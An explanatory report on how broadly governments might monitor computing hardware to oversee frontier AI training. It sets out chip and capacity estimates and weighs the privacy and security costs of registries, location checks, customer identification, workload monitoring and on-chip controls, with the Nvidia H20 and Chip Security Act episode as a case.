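# Privacy and proportionality in monitoring computing hardware: all machines or only frontier AI clusters

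## What does it mean to monitor computing hardware for AI risk?

In the debate about AI risk, monitoring computing hardware means collecting information about who owns the processors that train and run AI models, where they are, who rents them and what kind of work they do. Supporters want governments to know who is building frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day) while the work is still going on. A rule limited to the largest data centres would affect a handful of companies, but one that covered every chip able to run an AI model would affect anyone with a gaming PC. The designers of a monitoring scheme therefore have to decide which machines to cover and what information to collect about them.

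### Why hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Compute means processing capacity, or the number of operations that go into training or running a model. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are public anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and a finished model is just as easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and only one user at a time can have a given chip's output. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. They give four reasons why it could work:

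- Large-scale training is detectable. It takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and a great deal of electricity. One machine that Amazon's cloud division announced, with 20,000 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- Chips are excludable. A government can block a sale, and whoever holds a chip can cut off a user.
- Chips are quantifiable. An inspector can count them, and each model has a known speed.
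- Very few firms make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when the paper came out.

Frontier AI training has become easier to detect as it has grown. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months for 13 years, a 350-million-fold increase. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so frontier training now takes place in very large buildings.

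A satellite image shows a data centre but not the work inside it, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. An owner could also build a data centre underground, though Sastry and colleagues know of no AI supercomputer built that way.

An alternative to monitoring hardware is to regulate what people do with finished models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, prefers this approach. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that a model does no harm until someone uses it, so the law should punish harmful uses, as it does with most general-purpose tools. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use as well, but doubt that they would be enough for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, people can steal copies, and a design for a new pathogen can spread far beyond the computer that produced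 it. Training is the stage at which a frontier model needs a conspicuous amount of equipment. Most of the case for monitoring hardware depends on this argument.

### Units and machines

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. The research organisation Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

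Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for such work in those years, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A peak speed has to be stated with its number format because chips process shorter numbers faster. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and Sastry and colleagues assume they reach 30% of it. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and 20,000 of them would need about 39 days.

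Analysts often state the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing capacity. A thousand chips, each half as fast as an H100 in the same number format, count as 500 H100-equivalents.

Data-centre AI chips, such as the H100 and Google's TPU, are processors designed and sold for AI work in data centres. Consumer GPUs, such as Nvidia's GeForce cards, are graphics processors sold for personal computers, mostly for games. The H100 and consumer GPUs have a common ancestry. AI researchers began using graphics chips around 2010 to 2012 because they suited the arithmetic of neural networks. The H100 is a separate product with much faster links to neighbouring chips, so Howard goes too far in calling them the exact same hardware, but a consumer GPU can certainly run AI models and train small ones.

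A cluster is a set of chips networked so they can work on one task. Both Amazon's 20,000-chip machine and an eight-chip server in a university laboratory are clusters. In its summary of the compute paper, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that contributed to the paper, contrasted industrial-scale computing in halls the size of football fields with the graphics chip in a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster.

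Lawmakers separate large from small with a compute threshold, which is an amount of compute or a cluster size above which a duty or prohibition applies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the order lasted only until January 2025 but still counts it as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat.

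### Four scopes

Schemes for monitoring hardware can reach four different sets of machines, each containing the one before it.

1. Frontier clusters only: the few installations large enough to train a frontier model, such as those above the American order's threshold.
2. All data-centre AI chips: every H100, TPU or similar chip, including the eight in a university server room.
3. All AI-capable processors: consumer GPUs as well, and with them gaming PCs and the workstations of architects and film animators.
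4. All computing hardware: phones, laptops, office servers, and the small chips in cars and washing machines.

Narrow monitoring covers only data-centre AI chips, or only the largest clusters of them. Broad monitoring also covers consumer GPUs, personal computers or all computing hardware. For most people, the biggest step is from data-centre chips to consumer GPUs, because it extends monitoring from organisations to households. American export controls on AI chips have aimed to avoid this step by targeting chips used in data centres and making exceptions for consumer-grade ones.

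A threshold can blur these boundaries if it covers any cluster above a certain number of H100-equivalents, whatever chips the cluster contains. A high threshold would cover only frontier developers, while a low one would also cover universities and small firms, and could include a room full of networked gaming cards.

### Five kinds of monitoring

A chip registry is a record of who owns each covered chip and where it is. Manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer so an auditor could notice when chips go missing.

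Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. A registry needs a check like this because owners can move chips without telling anyone.

A know-your-customer rule requires a seller or cloud provider to identify its customers, much as banks must. Most AI developers rent their chips remotely, so a list of chip owners would miss them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government adopt such a scheme.

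Workload monitoring means collecting information about the kind of computation a chip performs, such as whether a cluster is training a model or answering users' questions. It doesn't have to involve reading the data or the code.

Inspection or enforcement on the device covers both visits by inspectors and controls built into the chip. For example, a chip might slow down or stop when a digital licence expires.

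Some of these methods are much closer to ready than others. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility, rating the use of cloud providers' billing records as deployable now and tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip as still needing research and development.

Which machines a scheme covers and how it monitors them are separate choices, so any of the five kinds of monitoring could apply to any of the four scopes.

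| Kind of monitoring | Frontier clusters only | All AI-capable processors |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A list of the chips in the largest data centres | A list of everyone who owns a gaming PC |
| Location verification | A check that a company's chips are still in the declared building | A check on where each person's computer is |
| Know-your-customer rule | A cloud provider identifies customers who rent enough compute for a frontier run | A shop identifies everyone who buys a graphics card |
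| Workload monitoring | An operator reports whether its cluster is training a model | A home computer reports what kind of program it is running |
| Inspection or enforcement on the device | Inspectors visit a data centre, or its chips need a licence | Inspectors visit homes, or graphics cards need a licence |

The right-hand column shows what most people fear when they hear of hardware monitoring, but the measures in the left-hand column can also cause harm. A cloud data centre holds the work of many customers, so careless workload monitoring there could expose trade secrets or personal data, even though a large company owns every chip. A bare registry of data-centre chips covers more machines than such monitoring and may well reveal less.

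### Who stands where

The first of five guardrails proposed by Sastry and colleagues is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips from compute governance. They argue that the supply chain for ordinary chips is much less concentrated, and that rules for all chips would do too much damage to privacy and economic growth and concentrate too much power. They add that consumers would never come near the thresholds under discussion, because renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. The calculation in their footnote is actually for a run the size of GPT-4's. At the same prices, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, which strengthens their point.

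The paper's nineteen authors are guarded in their support for monitoring even at this scope, and they differ over which of its mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Three of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, warn in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and concede that "some things are better ungoverned".

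Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, have drafted a treaty whose cluster threshold is far below the size of a frontier cluster.

Critics object that the whole approach involves surveillance and concentrates power. Howard argues that if the public can use powerful models only through restricted services, the few companies with full access gain an advantage that no regulator could offset, and that licensing would protect them from competitors. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), written for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, Thierer rejects global bans and "mass surveillance regimes" as unworkable and unwise. He would rely instead on continuous communication between countries and on informal norms. He has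 also warned of an "all-out war on computation", in which governments accept the real danger of authoritarian control to avert a hypothetical danger from AI.

Few serious proposals ask for the monitoring of every computer. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, who designed one of the best-known schemes for verifying what AI chips have done, and who calls policing people's use of their personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The two sides more or less agree that monitoring every computer would be intolerable, but disagree about whether a government could stop short of it. Howard argues that volunteers can link their home machines over the internet and train a large model together, so a rule that covers only data centres will miss some training. He says anyone determined to make the rule work will then need "global surveillance of all computers".

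This depends on whether AI can be trained across large numbers of scattered gaming GPUs. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged this infeasible, but they did not rule it out for the future. They also saw a risk that consumer-scale computing would become harder to separate from the AI computing that worries regulators. If that happens, they write, governments may have to rely more on tools other than compute governance. Howard's argument implies that a government already committed to controlling compute would extend the monitoring instead.

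## How much of the world's hardware has nothing to do with frontier AI?

Nearly all of the world's chips have nothing to do with frontier AI. Frontier AI's share is much larger when measured by computing capacity, because a single H100 can do as much AI arithmetic as about twenty ordinary gaming cards. Even so, frontier developers probably use less than half of the capacity in data-centre AI chips.

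### Counting chips

Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips and 0.00026% of chips of every kind, or about 1 in 385,000. The paper gives this ratio as "less than 1 in 400,000", which is slightly too low. "High-end" means the 7-nanometre manufacturing generation or newer, where a smaller number stands for finer features on the silicon. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the paper, described the method separately in 2024.

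The paper presents this as reassurance that rules aimed at AI chips should leave the overwhelming majority of chips alone. That is true, but the reassurance is weaker than it looks, because a count of all chips includes many that nobody would call computers and counts a tyre-pressure sensor the same as an H100. EMSNow's *Powering AI*, an electronics trade article, lists power chips, transceivers, controllers and sensors among the types of semiconductor.

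Sales data give a rough estimate of how many chips are made in total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, which dominated the market, sold about 770,000 data-centre AI chips in 2022. If those were 0.00026% of all chips, factories made some 300 billion chips that year, or nearly 40 for every person alive.

The 2022 percentages are out of date. The same sales data include about 6 million AI chips for the first nine months of 2024 alone, though by then they cover more designers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million in total by late 2025. Even if all 20 million had shipped in a single year, they would have been about one in 15,000 of the 300 billion.

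It is more useful to leave out sensors and compare AI chips with the devices that broad monitoring might plausibly reach. Manufacturers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones, 250 million or more personal computers, and 40 million desktop graphics cards a year. These are round numbers assumed for scale, and gaming laptops would add to the graphics card figure. On those assumptions, all the AI chips shipped up to the end of 2025 number fewer than the phones shipped in one week.

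### Counting silicon

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Much of the apparent twelvefold rise in three years, from the earlier "less than 1%", comes from differences in how the shares were measured, although demand for AI chips did grow enormously.

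Sastry and colleagues counted finished chips, while Epoch measured wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into dies. AI dies are very large. An H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres, compared with roughly 100 for a phone's main processor, so a wafer that could hold several hundred phone processors fits only about 60 H100 dies.

If an AI die takes up eight times the area of every other die made on these production lines, the 12% of wafers used for AI would hold 1.5 AI dies for every 88 other dies, or 1.7% of all dies. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its main product by late 2025, each contain two dies, so the AI share of finished chips would be lower, perhaps near 1%. The denominators also differ, since Epoch's covers only the 3- to 5-nanometre generations and the 2022 estimate's includes everything from 7 nanometres down.

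Epoch also found that the same four companies took over 90% of high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging process that joins this memory to the logic dies. So one year's AI chips account for about 1%, 12% or 90% of advanced production, depending on the stage of manufacture. The 90% figure is the most encouraging for narrow monitoring, because a regulator would find few chips unrelated to AI at that stage.

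### Counting capacity

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, comparing chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100's peak in that format is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, put the total sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At full load, they would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. That release relied on Nvidia's accounts up to October 2025. Epoch later estimated the total at about 20 million for the end of 2025.

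The total in H100-equivalents happens to match the number of physical chips, also about 20 million. The first figure counts one of Google's smaller TPUs as a fifth of an H100 and Nvidia's GB200 as about two and a half.

All of these are estimates, mostly worked back from revenue and prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that typically run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so its total of 6.8 million was close to Nvidia's 7 million, though the individual figures were less accurate. Epoch's data leave out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, and they still count chips that have since been retired.

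The gaming hardware in people's homes adds up to roughly 10 million H100-equivalents, half the capacity of all the data-centre AI chips sold. This estimate assumes that 200 million consumer GPUs are in use, based on five years of desktop sales at 40 million a year. It also assumes that the average one matches a mid-range card of recent years, which reaches about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or one-twentieth of an H100. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, so the table also shows a low and a high case.

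| | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer GPUs in use (assumed) | 100 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Average peak speed, 8-bit operations per second (assumed) | 50 trillion | 100 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Their total capacity, in H100-equivalents | 2.5 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Data-centre AI chips' share of the combined capacity | 89% | 66% | 40% |

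Data-centre AI chips, a negligible fraction of the world's chips, held between 40% and 89% of this combined capacity at the end of 2025, with two-thirds as a reasonable central guess. Including phones and ordinary processors would lower the share. But peak speed overstates what gaming cards contribute, because they sit idle for much of the day, and the estimate doesn't address whether scattered cards could do a data centre's work.

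The data centres' share is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so sales that year added about 13 million H100-equivalents. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would add another 33 million and bring the total above 50 million. If the gaming cards stayed at 10 million, the data-centre share would rise to about 84%.

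### Counting people

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most of the world's data-centre AI chip capacity belongs to a few very large technology companies, the "hyperscalers": Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. Smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, universities and others own the capacity outside this group.

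Extending a monitoring scheme from data-centre chips to consumer GPUs would cover about 50% more computing capacity, but it would raise the number of owners from thousands (a guess) to perhaps 200 million, on the central assumption above. Extending it to phones would cover billions of people, most of whom will never train an AI model.

Counting owners leaves out the people whose work runs on someone else's chips, though. OpenAI alone serves around one billion users from data centres.

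### Who uses the data-centre chips

Even if monitoring covered only data-centre AI chips, it would reach a lot of hardware that has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers used in December 2025, whether owned or rented. The totals include research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

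| Developer | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the 20 million sold. But some of those 20 million were not yet running at the end of 2025, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share would then be 38% or 51%.

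That post, published four months before the table's estimates, puts OpenAI at 10% to 15% of the running total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for 20% to 30%, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta for roughly another 15%. The post concludes that the five together probably use less than half. This is right on most assumptions, but with the newer figures and the longest delay they would use just over half.

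The five are also not the whole frontier. Epoch hasn't yet covered the leading Chinese developers, or the teams at Microsoft and Amazon that build their own large models. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips adds about 3%. Even if all those chips were used for frontier AI, including them would raise frontier AI's share by only eight or nine percentage points. It is harder to put a limit on what the Microsoft and Amazon teams would add, since nobody outside the two companies seems to know how much compute they use.

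It is also somewhat unclear what counts as frontier AI. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says it has no definition of a "frontier AI" use. A video-generation model, for example, might or might not count.

Epoch doesn't attempt a full breakdown of how the remaining capacity is used, but its likely candidates include smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and AI for biology, robotics, sound and images. Recommender systems are a major use. The software that orders an Instagram feed is now a large AI model, and outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta's AI compute was split about evenly between recommendations and frontier AI. Google says that about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which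 rents much of it to outside customers.

Even the frontier developers use much of their compute for things other than building new models. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and about half to serve users. If the other four divided theirs the same way, which is a guess, frontier research and development used about a fifth of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. The long training runs that most interest regulators used less than that. Epoch found in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A scheme that monitored every data-centre AI chip to find frontier training would therefore mostly monitor chips doing something else.

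This may not stay true for long. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than the world. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch calls this naive, and growth at that pace would need a great deal of money and electricity. But if something like it happens, monitoring all data-centre AI chips will cover nearly the same hardware as monitoring frontier developers by the early 2030s, and the objection that narrow monitoring mostly catches bystanders will be much weaker.

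### The four scopes compared

Frontier clusters are few because they are so big. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) presents data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

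The lapsed American reporting rule set its threshold at roughly 100,000 H100s in one data centre. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have filled 200 clusters of that size. The actual number of clusters at or above the threshold must have been far smaller, since many of the chips are in smaller installations and some sites are several times larger.

In the table below, "frontier AI" means all use by Epoch's five developers, including serving their customers. The two broader rows depend on the assumed figures for consumer devices. The estimate of 3% by number is based on an assumed average of one H100-equivalent per chip for the five developers.

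| Scope | Devices covered | Owners | Share used for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier clusters only | Far fewer than 200 installations at the end of 2025 | A few very large technology and cloud companies | Probably most; no direct estimate |
| All data-centre AI chips | About 20 million chips | Mostly the hyperscalers, then smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, universities and others | About 30–50% of capacity |
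| All AI-capable processors | The same, plus about 200 million consumer GPUs | Hundreds of millions of people and firms | About a fifth of capacity; about 3% by number |
| All computing hardware | Billions of phones and PCs, and the small chips in cars and appliances | Almost everyone | Close to zero by number |

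## What would monitoring reveal about the people who use the hardware?

Extending a chip registry from data-centre chips to every AI-capable processor would add hundreds of millions of people to a list of companies and institutions. How much privacy those people would lose depends on what the registry records. A data-centre rack stays where it is installed, so its location is a business address, but a laptop's location can reveal where its owner lives.

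Sastry and colleagues write that monitoring what someone computes "could reveal private and sensitive information", because almost every part of modern life, from work and politics to health and leisure, involves computers. They add that most of the measures they discuss apply to companies that develop models, not consumers.

Monitoring could also expose information that companies want to protect. AI developers increasingly keep quiet about how much compute went into a model, and sometimes only a few employees know. A competitor or a foreign government could use the figure to work out what it would cost to build an equivalent. Cloud tenants, who rent space on someone else's machines, want to protect the data they keep there. A hospital that stores patient records on a rented server wants to be sure that nobody monitoring the server can read them, and the hospital may have nothing to do with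 AI.

### Registries and location checks

A registry entry for a data-centre chip would hold a serial number, an owner, an address and a history of transfers. None of this is personal information, but together the entries would show how much computing capacity a company has and how fast it is expanding. Cloud providers publish little about the location or capacity of their large data centres, partly for security, and armed forces publish even less.

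The same entry for a gaming PC would show that a named person at a certain address owns an expensive computer. That is about as much as the car registers kept by most countries disclose, although cars pose a physical danger that graphics cards don't. Sastry and colleagues point out that governments already record border crossings and many payments. American businesses, for example, must report cash receipts above $10,000. But before anyone sets up a chip registry, Sastry and colleagues want to know how a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse it.

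Location verification adds little to a registry when the chips are in a data centre, because an honest owner has already declared which building they are in. Nvidia has marketed location tracking as a convenience. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, lets data-centre operators track their chips' location, power use and temperature, and was opt-in at first, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

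Repeated location checks on a portable computer would record where its owner goes and when. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving the hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. Leaving names out of such a record therefore protects people very little. A laptop moves less than a phone, and a desktop gaming PC hardly moves at all, but regular check-ins from a desktop would still show when its owner is at home and using it.

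The loss of privacy depends a good deal on how precise and frequent the location checks are. Export control mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in, and a monthly check of the country would reveal only a person's longer trips abroad.

### Identifying customers

According to Ansari, a know-your-customer rule would have a cloud provider record a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and the purpose of the work. For a start-up, that purpose may be its most valuable secret. The provider would also keep a running total of the customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when they reached a set fraction of the compute threshold. It could do this without looking at the customer's data or code, since it already counts chip-hours for billing.

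Sastry and colleagues think that a rule of this kind would place almost no privacy burden on consumers if it applied only to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute. But Ansari notes that a customer can split its work among several providers and stay under the threshold at each. To prevent this, providers would have to pool their records or send them all to a regulator. Those records would have to include many smaller customers, because nobody can tell in advance which small accounts belong together.

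A shop that had to identify everyone who bought a graphics card would learn each buyer's name and perhaps keep a copy of their passport. It would not learn what the buyer did with the card, and it already knows the names of customers who pay by bank card. For personal computers, an identity check at purchase is therefore less intrusive than a later location check, though the reverse is usually true in data centres.

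### What power and memory use disclose

A chip receives only a long series of basic instructions, which are hard to interpret, so most proposals for workload monitoring rely on indirect signs such as power use, network traffic and memory use.

Power use and network traffic together indicate fairly well what kind of work a data centre is doing. Training runs draw a lot of power continuously, while clusters that serve users constantly exchange data with the internet. Ansari cites software that distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using power, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic. The tests covered ten types of model in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. Power use alone is a poor guide, because climate simulations and financial models also keep a data centre busy for days.

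An error rate of 5% would be tolerable for the largest clusters. If there were 200 of them, all innocent, the software would wrongly flag about ten, and an inspector could call the operators. If the software checked 200 million consumer GPUs once, the rough worldwide total assumed earlier, it would wrongly flag 10 million. The actual error rate on home computers could be higher or lower, since the tests didn't include them.

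Indirect signs also reveal far more about a person than about a company. In *Current Events*, Clark, Mustafa and colleagues (2013) measured the electricity a computer drew from a wall socket while it loaded web pages. They trained software to recognise 51 pages from the pattern, and when it named a page, it was right 99% of the time. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) ran a spy program on the same graphics processor as a web browser. The program tracked how much of the processor's memory was free, and from this it could tell, about 90% of the time, which of 200 popular websites the user had opened. The researchers could also measure the intervals between keystrokes as someone typed a password. In a test closer to cloud conditions, they recovered part of the structure of another program's neural network, which is both a trade secret and a tenant's data.

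Both experiments used frequent measurements and a fixed list of websites, so they show what is possible under favorable conditions. An hourly total of electricity use would not reveal which page someone was reading. But a regulator looking for AI training on home computers would need detailed readings to distinguish it from games and video editing, and those readings can also reveal what people are doing on their computers.

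| What a monitor records | About a rented cluster | About a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The size of a customer's job | When and for how long someone uses it |
| Power use | Whether a large job is running without a break | The same hours of use and, in fine detail, which web page is open |
| Network traffic | Whether a model is being trained or is serving users | Which online services a person uses |
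| Memory use and activity inside the chip | The kind of computation, and perhaps part of a model's design | Which website or program is open |

After the 2018 experiments, Nvidia changed its drivers so that, by default, ordinary programs could no longer read the chip's performance counters, which tally its internal activity. Ansari describes a proposal to use the H100's counters for AI governance. They already record arithmetic operations, memory access and power, so this would be the cheapest way to measure compute on the chip. On a personal computer, it would give a regulator access to counters that Nvidia had restricted because they leaked information.

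People also use home computers to avoid being watched. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) counts privacy among the benefits of small AI models, since someone who runs one on their own device doesn't have to send anything to a cloud company. A person might ask such a model about an illness or a divorce. Workload monitoring on the device wouldn't necessarily record the question, but it could record that the person used a private model and when they used it.

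### Inspection and remote control

A data centre is a workplace, where an inspector may see equipment and layouts that the company would like to keep secret. Inspecting a gaming PC could mean entering someone's bedroom. Courts treat homes and business premises differently, which is relevant to the legal tests of proportionality.

Controls built into the chip avoid the visit but create their own records. A chip that needs a fresh licence every month has to identify itself to a licensing server each time, usually over the internet, and the connection reveals its approximate location. A licensing scheme for personal computers would therefore also be a registry and a rough location check, even if its designers didn't intend that. Ansari describes a more intrusive design, in which a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case, monitors every instruction and all the data passing to and from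 the AI chip. It might report only a count of operations, but the owner would have to trust that it reported nothing else.

The greater harm from putting reporting or shut-off functions on every device is to security. These functions have to accept outside commands and resist the owner's attempts to disable them, and both features would be useful to an attacker. Sastry and colleagues warn that remote kill switches could let someone else take control, and that central stores of information about computing would attract thieves.

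Intruders could misuse a monitoring system, as they have misused the wiretapping functions that many governments require in telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders activated the wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Centrally stored records can also be stolen. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed the theft of background-check files on 21.5 million people.

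Monitoring only frontier AI clusters reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Data-centre operators employ security staff and can install an urgent update in days, whereas millions of home users never would. But many people depend on each data centre, so one successful attack on its chips could interrupt hospitals and banks as well as chatbots. If the chips needed licences to run, anyone who kept the licensing server offline for long enough could stop all of them without attacking the chips themselves. One design in Ansari's survey spreads thousands of small off-switches across each chip and stores the keys for checking licences in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a thief who stole the matching signing key could issue licences for as long as the chips lasted.

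### Nvidia and the H20

Nvidia has been the most vocal in making the security argument. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) attributed the piece to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and listed machines that contain Nvidia processors, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

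His historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for investigators. Nvidia is right that the chip failed and that researchers found a serious flaw in it. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. This is good evidence that people would bypass a mandatory control, but weaker evidence that the control would expose them to criminals. The wiretapping cases support that fear better.

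Nvidia also had money at stake, because it had been expecting to sell hundreds of thousands more of its H20 chips in China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who, it said, had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia denied having any backdoors.

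The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips, including the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May that Congress had not passed. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which translates the statement, shows that the regulator invoked China's personal information law as well as its cybersecurity and data security laws. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government reported in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) that the authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government work. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may have welcomed a reason to complain. Even so, a tracking requirement that had only been proposed gave it grounds for distrusting the hardware.

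In Reber's article, Nvidia accepted monitoring software only if it was optional and under the customer's control. But on 30 November 2026, while under investigation over chips that may have reached China, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the US Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. CBS News's *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. That is under 2% of the 7 million recent AI chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The software also checks whether each chip is genuine, according to the Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

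Requiring a location check is consistent with what Nvidia said about kill switches, but the company can no longer argue that tracking is acceptable only when the customer chooses it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia's industry association had called the same requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

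The bill is fairly mild. A company could satisfy it with site inspections or sworn declarations instead of a signal from the chip, and it doesn't let anyone switch a chip off. Congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connected, which would come much closer to what Reber warned about.

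### Scanning phones for illegal images

No government has made every personal computer report its workload. The nearest precedent is client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or laptop checks the owner's pictures or messages for illegal material, usually images of child sexual abuse.

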